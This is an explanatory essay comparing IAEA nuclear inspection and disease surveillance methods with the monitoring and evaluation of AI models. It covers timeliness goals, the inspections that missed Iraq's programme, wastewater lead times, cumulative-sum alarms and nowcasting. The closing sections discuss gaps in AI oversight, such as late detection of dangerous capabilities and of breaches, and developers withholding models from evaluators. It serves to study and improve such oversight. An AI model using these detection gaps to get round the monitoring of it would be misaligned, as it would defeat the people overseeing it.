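The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs inspections, called safeguards, to check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert civilian nuclear material to make them. The numerical targets for these inspections came from an advisory group, according to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005). The targets are based on the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium,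 or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235.

The next number is the conversion time, which is how long a country would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary assumes that the country has already built the facilities it needs, practised with substitute materials and tested the rest of the weapon. The IAEA uses the conversion time as a guide to how quickly it should detect a diversion, and the resulting "timeliness goal" determines how often inspectors visit.

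| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as oxides or other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals in the first two rows are longer than the conversion times. A country that took plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could have weapon parts ready almost three weeks before the next one. Unannounced inspections would make this riskier. If they came at random times, once a month on average, any ten-day period would have a 28% chance of including one.

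Cochran finds a conversion time of 7–10 days reasonable for metal. He estimates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he thinks three weeks is too long for compounds, and that a country that already has a plant for extracting plutonium could convert used fuel in no more time than compounds. He also objects that even detection within ten days would leave no time for diplomacy, because the IAEA's staff could not write a report and get it through the agency's board to the UN Security Council that quickly. The permitted delay in detection should be the conversion time minus the time needed to respond, and for plutonium metal the result is negative. Inspecting more often can't solve this, so the remaining options are to keep such material out of a country or to prepare the response in advance.

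The IAEA doesn't always meet its timeliness goals either. In 2000 it fully met them at 85% of facilities with plutonium, highly enriched uranium or similar material, and partly met them at another 7%, according to FDD (2017), an American think tank.

During a visit, inspectors check a sample of the material. The IAEA plans for a 90% chance of detecting a missing significant quantity where it wants high assurance and 20% where it accepts less. It usually sets the false-alarm probability at 5% or below. Suppose a store has 100 containers, each holding 0.8 kg of plutonium, and the operator has replaced ten of them with dummies. An inspector who can always recognise a dummy has a 90% chance of finding at least one by checking 20 containers at random, and a 27% chance by checking three.

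This works less well in a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium, because inspectors there have to measure liquids and powders. By Cochran's figures, a plant that processes 800 tonnes of fuel a year extracts about 8 tonnes of plutonium, and measurements may disagree by up to 1% of that, which is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An operator could therefore take a little at a time and the measurement error would hide the loss. In *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress, the Office of Technology Assessment also doubted that material accounting could reliably detect the loss of one bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a large plant.

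### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, the IAEA's main task was to check the sites that countries had declared. In Iraq, these were two small reactors, a fuel laboratory and a store at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that inspectors visited twice a year and that the declared areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. After a visit in November 1990, the IAEA reported no evidence of diversion, according to the London Review of Books (1991).

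By then Iraq had been working on secret ways to enrich uranium for nine years. Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the whole weapons programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers and may have cost $5–10 billion. According to the Washington Institute, the IAEA later found nuclear activities at 30 sites, only one of which Iraq had declared. More sensitive measurements at the declared site would have made little difference, because the secret enrichment programme didn't depend on the material there.

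The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors. Thorne took part in the search. The first team arrived in May 1991 looking for centrifuges, the usual modern way to enrich uranium. At a site called Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers, the inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets, but didn't know what they were for.

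Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Veterans of the Manhattan Project examined pictures of Tarmiya and helped establish that the discs were magnets for electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Thorne's lesson was to keep an open mind about methods that look obsolete. In AI terms, this was a weakness in the threat model, and sending more inspectors to look for centrifuges might not have fixed it.

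A second team chased the magnets from one military camp to another and finally photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying equipment out of a rear exit. On 7 July 1991 Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

Inspectors learned even later of a plan to divert material they had been monitoring. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered scientists to take highly enriched uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and build a bomb within six months. The November inspection took place three months later. According to *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997), the plan became known only in 1995, when the general who had overseen the weapons programme defected. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents.

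The project was several months behind schedule when bombing stopped it in January 1991. Even so, a country that removed the fuel just after one inspection would have had almost six months before the next, which was as much time as the plan allowed for the whole job.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

In response to Iraq, the IAEA began looking in 1993 for ways to check whether a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, points out that the protocol is voluntary. A country that accepts it has to report on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including uranium mines and activities that don't involve nuclear material. Inspectors can compare these reports with each other and with what they find during inspections,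 so an undeclared plant is harder to hide.

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary says the agency now plans inspections by working out the plausible paths to a weapon. On one path, a country takes used fuel from a declared store, secretly extracts plutonium at a declared plant, and converts it to metal at a hidden site. Inspectors who miss the first step may still catch the second. The glossary therefore defines detection time as the estimated time available to detect a step on such a path.

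If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or secret activity in a country with the protocol, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use. It may then set longer timeliness goals and inspect declared sites less intensively. This saves money, and a country without secret plants would find it hard to use diverted material quickly. But if the conclusion is wrong, the IAEA will have relaxed its checks in a country that does have a secret plant.

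The Office of Technology Assessment expected the IAEA to depend on member states to share what their spies and satellites found, and the protocol hasn't made it an intelligence agency. Even before the protocol, the IAEA could request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but these inspections require the country's permission. If the country refuses, the IAEA can only take the dispute to the Security Council.

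### Layers of disease surveillance

Health departments also combine sources that differ in speed and reliability. Sewage testing detects viruses from people who never see a doctor, including some without symptoms, but it doesn't identify who is ill. Emergency departments record symptoms on the day a patient arrives, but many illnesses share symptoms. A laboratory test can confirm the cause, but only for patients whose doctors order it.

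Few people with acute stomach illness are tested. *Wastewater surveillance as an early warning indicator for norovirus* (Irwin, Prystajecky and colleagues, 2026) cites a Canadian study in which only 14.5% of people with such an illness sought medical care, and doctors ordered tests for 12.5% of those who did. Confirmed cases can therefore come from at most about 1.8% of the people who fall ill.

Irwin and colleagues compared the timing of three measures of norovirus in British Columbia from January 2021 to September 2025. They used 6,167 sewage samples from 12 treatment plants serving 57% of the population, and records of 1,252 norovirus-related hospital admissions and 237,365 emergency visits for vomiting, nausea or diarrhoea. They shifted the weekly sewage figures forwards and backwards in time to see where they best matched the hospital figures.

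| Comparison with sewage | Best match | Correlation at best match |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions | Sewage two weeks earlier | 0.71 |
| Emergency visits | Same week | 0.83 |

The sewage signal came two weeks before hospital admissions but no earlier than emergency visits. When the researchers adjusted for the volume of water in the sewers, emergency visits came a week before the sewage signal. A health department that already tracks emergency visits would gain little time by also monitoring sewage, but it would gain a second source of data with different errors.

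The two-week lead is uncertain, because the correlation with admissions was almost as high (0.69) with no time shift. Weekly data also can't reveal a lead of a few days. And a correlation over several years doesn't show that an alarm based on sewage would have sounded before each outbreak.

For other viruses, how far sewage monitoring runs ahead of clinical detection varies. In a city of a million people, *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus* found that sewage signals preceded patients' diagnoses by five days for COVID-19 and nine or ten for influenza, but gave no earlier warning of respiratory syncytial virus. Any lead was hard to confirm in a German study, *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater*, which cites other work in which sewage lagged about a week behind ordinary influenza surveillance.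 According to *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, part of the apparent lead can also come from slow clinical reporting.

### When to raise an alarm

In British Columbia, 99.9% of sewage samples contained the more common of the two norovirus groups, so an alarm triggered by any trace of it would have gone off for nearly every sample. The alarm threshold also matters for rarer viruses. *High Sensitivity and Specificity of Dormitory-Level Wastewater Surveillance for COVID-19* reports that at Syracuse University in 2020, sewage tests used to predict cases a week ahead had a false-alarm rate of 33% when any trace of the virus counted as an alarm. Requiring enough virus to measure lowered the rate to 15%, but may have caused the tests to miss some cases.

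A health department can also add up small increases over several weeks. This method, called a cumulative sum, compares each week's count $x_t$ with a reference value *r* a little above normal:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - r)$$

The alarm sounds when the sum $S_t$ reaches a chosen limit. The sum can't fall below zero, so a quiet month doesn't hide a later rise. Suppose a town normally has 20 cases a week, and its health department uses a reference value of 23.

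| Week | Cases | Cases minus 23 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | −5 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 26 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 27 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 | 28 | 5 | 12 |
| 7 | 29 | 6 | 18 |

With a limit of 8, the alarm sounds in week 6. With a limit of 15, it sounds in week 7.

The lower limit causes more false alarms. If weekly case counts normally vary around 20 with a standard deviation of 4.5, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm a year with a limit of 8 and one every eight or nine years with a limit of 15. If cases suddenly jump to 30 a week, the higher limit delays the alarm by about a week on average. Whether that delay matters depends on what the department would do with the extra week.

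A simpler rule would raise an alarm in any week with at least 33 cases. It would raise false alarms about as rarely as the cumulative sum with a limit of 15, but it would take about four months on average to detect a lasting rise from 20 to 26 cases a week, compared with about six weeks for the cumulative sum.

### Correcting for cases not yet reported

During an outbreak, the newest counts are always too low because some reports haven't arrived. The delay between falling ill and appearing in the statistics ranges from days for influenza to months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS, according to *Nowcast-It*. Epidemiologists correct for it by "nowcasting", or estimating the present total from incomplete reports. In the simplest version, if $C_t$ cases from day *t* have arrived by today, *T*, and a share $F(T-t)$ of cases normally arrives within that time, the estimated total is

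$$\hat{N}_t = \frac{C_t}{F(T-t)}$$

Here is an invented example in which today is Thursday.

| Day of illness | Reported so far | Usual share reported by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Tuesday | 96 | 80% | 120 |
| Wednesday | 84 | 60% | 140 |
| Thursday | 54 | 30% | 180 |

The corrected figures show that the outbreak is growing, although the reported ones seem to show it fading. The latest estimate is also the least certain. If laboratories have sped up and already reported 40% of Thursday's cases, the true total is 135, and the growth has stopped.

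The usual delay is hard to estimate because recent cases with long delays are missing from the data, as *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* explains. A simple average of recent delays would be too short. Delays also change during an epidemic. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that ignoring such changes could badly bias the results, and that delays also depended on the day of the week. *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* evaluated the city's estimates for March to May 2020, when the median delay was two days. Estimates based on the previous two weeks were more accurate than those based on the previous three. The city used the method from *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* (McGough, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), which also takes into account that today's infections come from earlier ones, so the total is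 unlikely to change sharply from one day to the next.

### Applying these methods to AI

Nuclear inspectors and health departments both have to ask whether a warning leaves enough time to act. *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* reports that testing sewage at a New York school gave one day's notice of COVID-19 cases, which was too little to stop the first infected person from passing on the virus. Before release, AI developers can hold a model back until a slow test is finished, but they lose this advantage once staff are using the model internally or anyone can download it. Safeguards that take three months to build then have to be ready before the alarm, just as diplomacy has to begin before a country has taken plutonium metal.

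Both systems also use quick, unreliable signals to decide where to use slower, more reliable methods. Inspectors went to Iraqi military camps because of photographs of buried discs, and a rise in sewage readings can prompt doctors to order more laboratory tests. AI evaluators already screen models with benchmarks before calling in experts, but mostly around a release. A suspicious pattern in how customers use a model could trigger expert testing at any time, if an outside evaluator still had access and staff to spare. For comparison, the IAEA had its first team in Iraq about six weeks after the Security Council's resolution.

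The IAEA also treats a refusal of access as a possible sign of diversion that it has to resolve. AI evaluators could do something similar without a new law. If a developer withheld an internal model or cut the testing period short, the evaluator would record "unresolved" for the affected danger instead of "no finding". The developer might have a good reason, such as security, but readers would know the question was still open.

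After a late detection, investigators go back through old records to find out what they missed. In Iraq, they used the country's documents to reconstruct a decade of work. South Africa's government made this easier. In 1993 it announced that it had built nuclear weapons in the 1980s and secretly dismantled them, and it invited the IAEA to visit all the sites involved, according to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute. Anthropic similarly searched 481 million transcripts for breaches like those it had already found.

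A developer could keep old versions of its models and run each new capability test on them. If a test written in November found a dangerous capability in a model finished in June, the developer would know it had missed the capability for at least five months. It could then check which earlier null results to withdraw. Repeating this for every late detection would gradually show how long detection usually takes, which nobody can currently estimate well.

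That record would have to be much larger before anyone could correct AI incident counts the way epidemiologists correct case counts. The earliest of the 2026 breaches went unnoticed for at least six months, so the count for any recent quarter is probably too low, but there are too few cases to estimate by how much. Nowcasting also can't estimate how many breaches will never be detected.

### Inspection rights and confirmed cases

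The IAEA's routine inspections rest on binding agreements between countries and the agency, whereas most AI evaluators get access by contract or invitation. The IAEA's access is less assured when it looks for undeclared activities. Inspectors got broad rights to search Iraq only after a war, and countries can decline the Additional Protocol. Still, even a right to visit on a fixed schedule would be more than most evaluators have, because a developer couldn't cancel the next visit after a bad report.

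AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the significant quantity or the conversion time. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, and engineers can estimate how long it takes to shape the metal. Nobody can say with similar confidence how much virology skill makes a model dangerous, or how many weeks would pass between its release and an attack. Evaluators could still publish their assumptions, as the IAEA does, so that critics like Cochran can dispute them.

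Disease surveillance depends on having many confirmed cases. Irwin and colleagues could measure how far sewage data led hospital admissions because they had 246 weeks of data and more than a thousand admissions. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have no comparable data, so their position is closer to the IAEA's. The IAEA's 90% detection probability comes from planning how many items to sample, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought it impossible to determine how effective safeguards were as a whole.

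The cumulative sum has a similar requirement, since nobody can set a sensible limit without knowing the normal variation. A few model releases a year are too few to show this, but daily records of how people use a model might. A developer could count the requests that its filters flag as attempts to build a weapon, learn how much the number usually varies, and investigate when small increases add up. It would have to reset the baseline whenever it changed the filters, or the change could set off the alarm.
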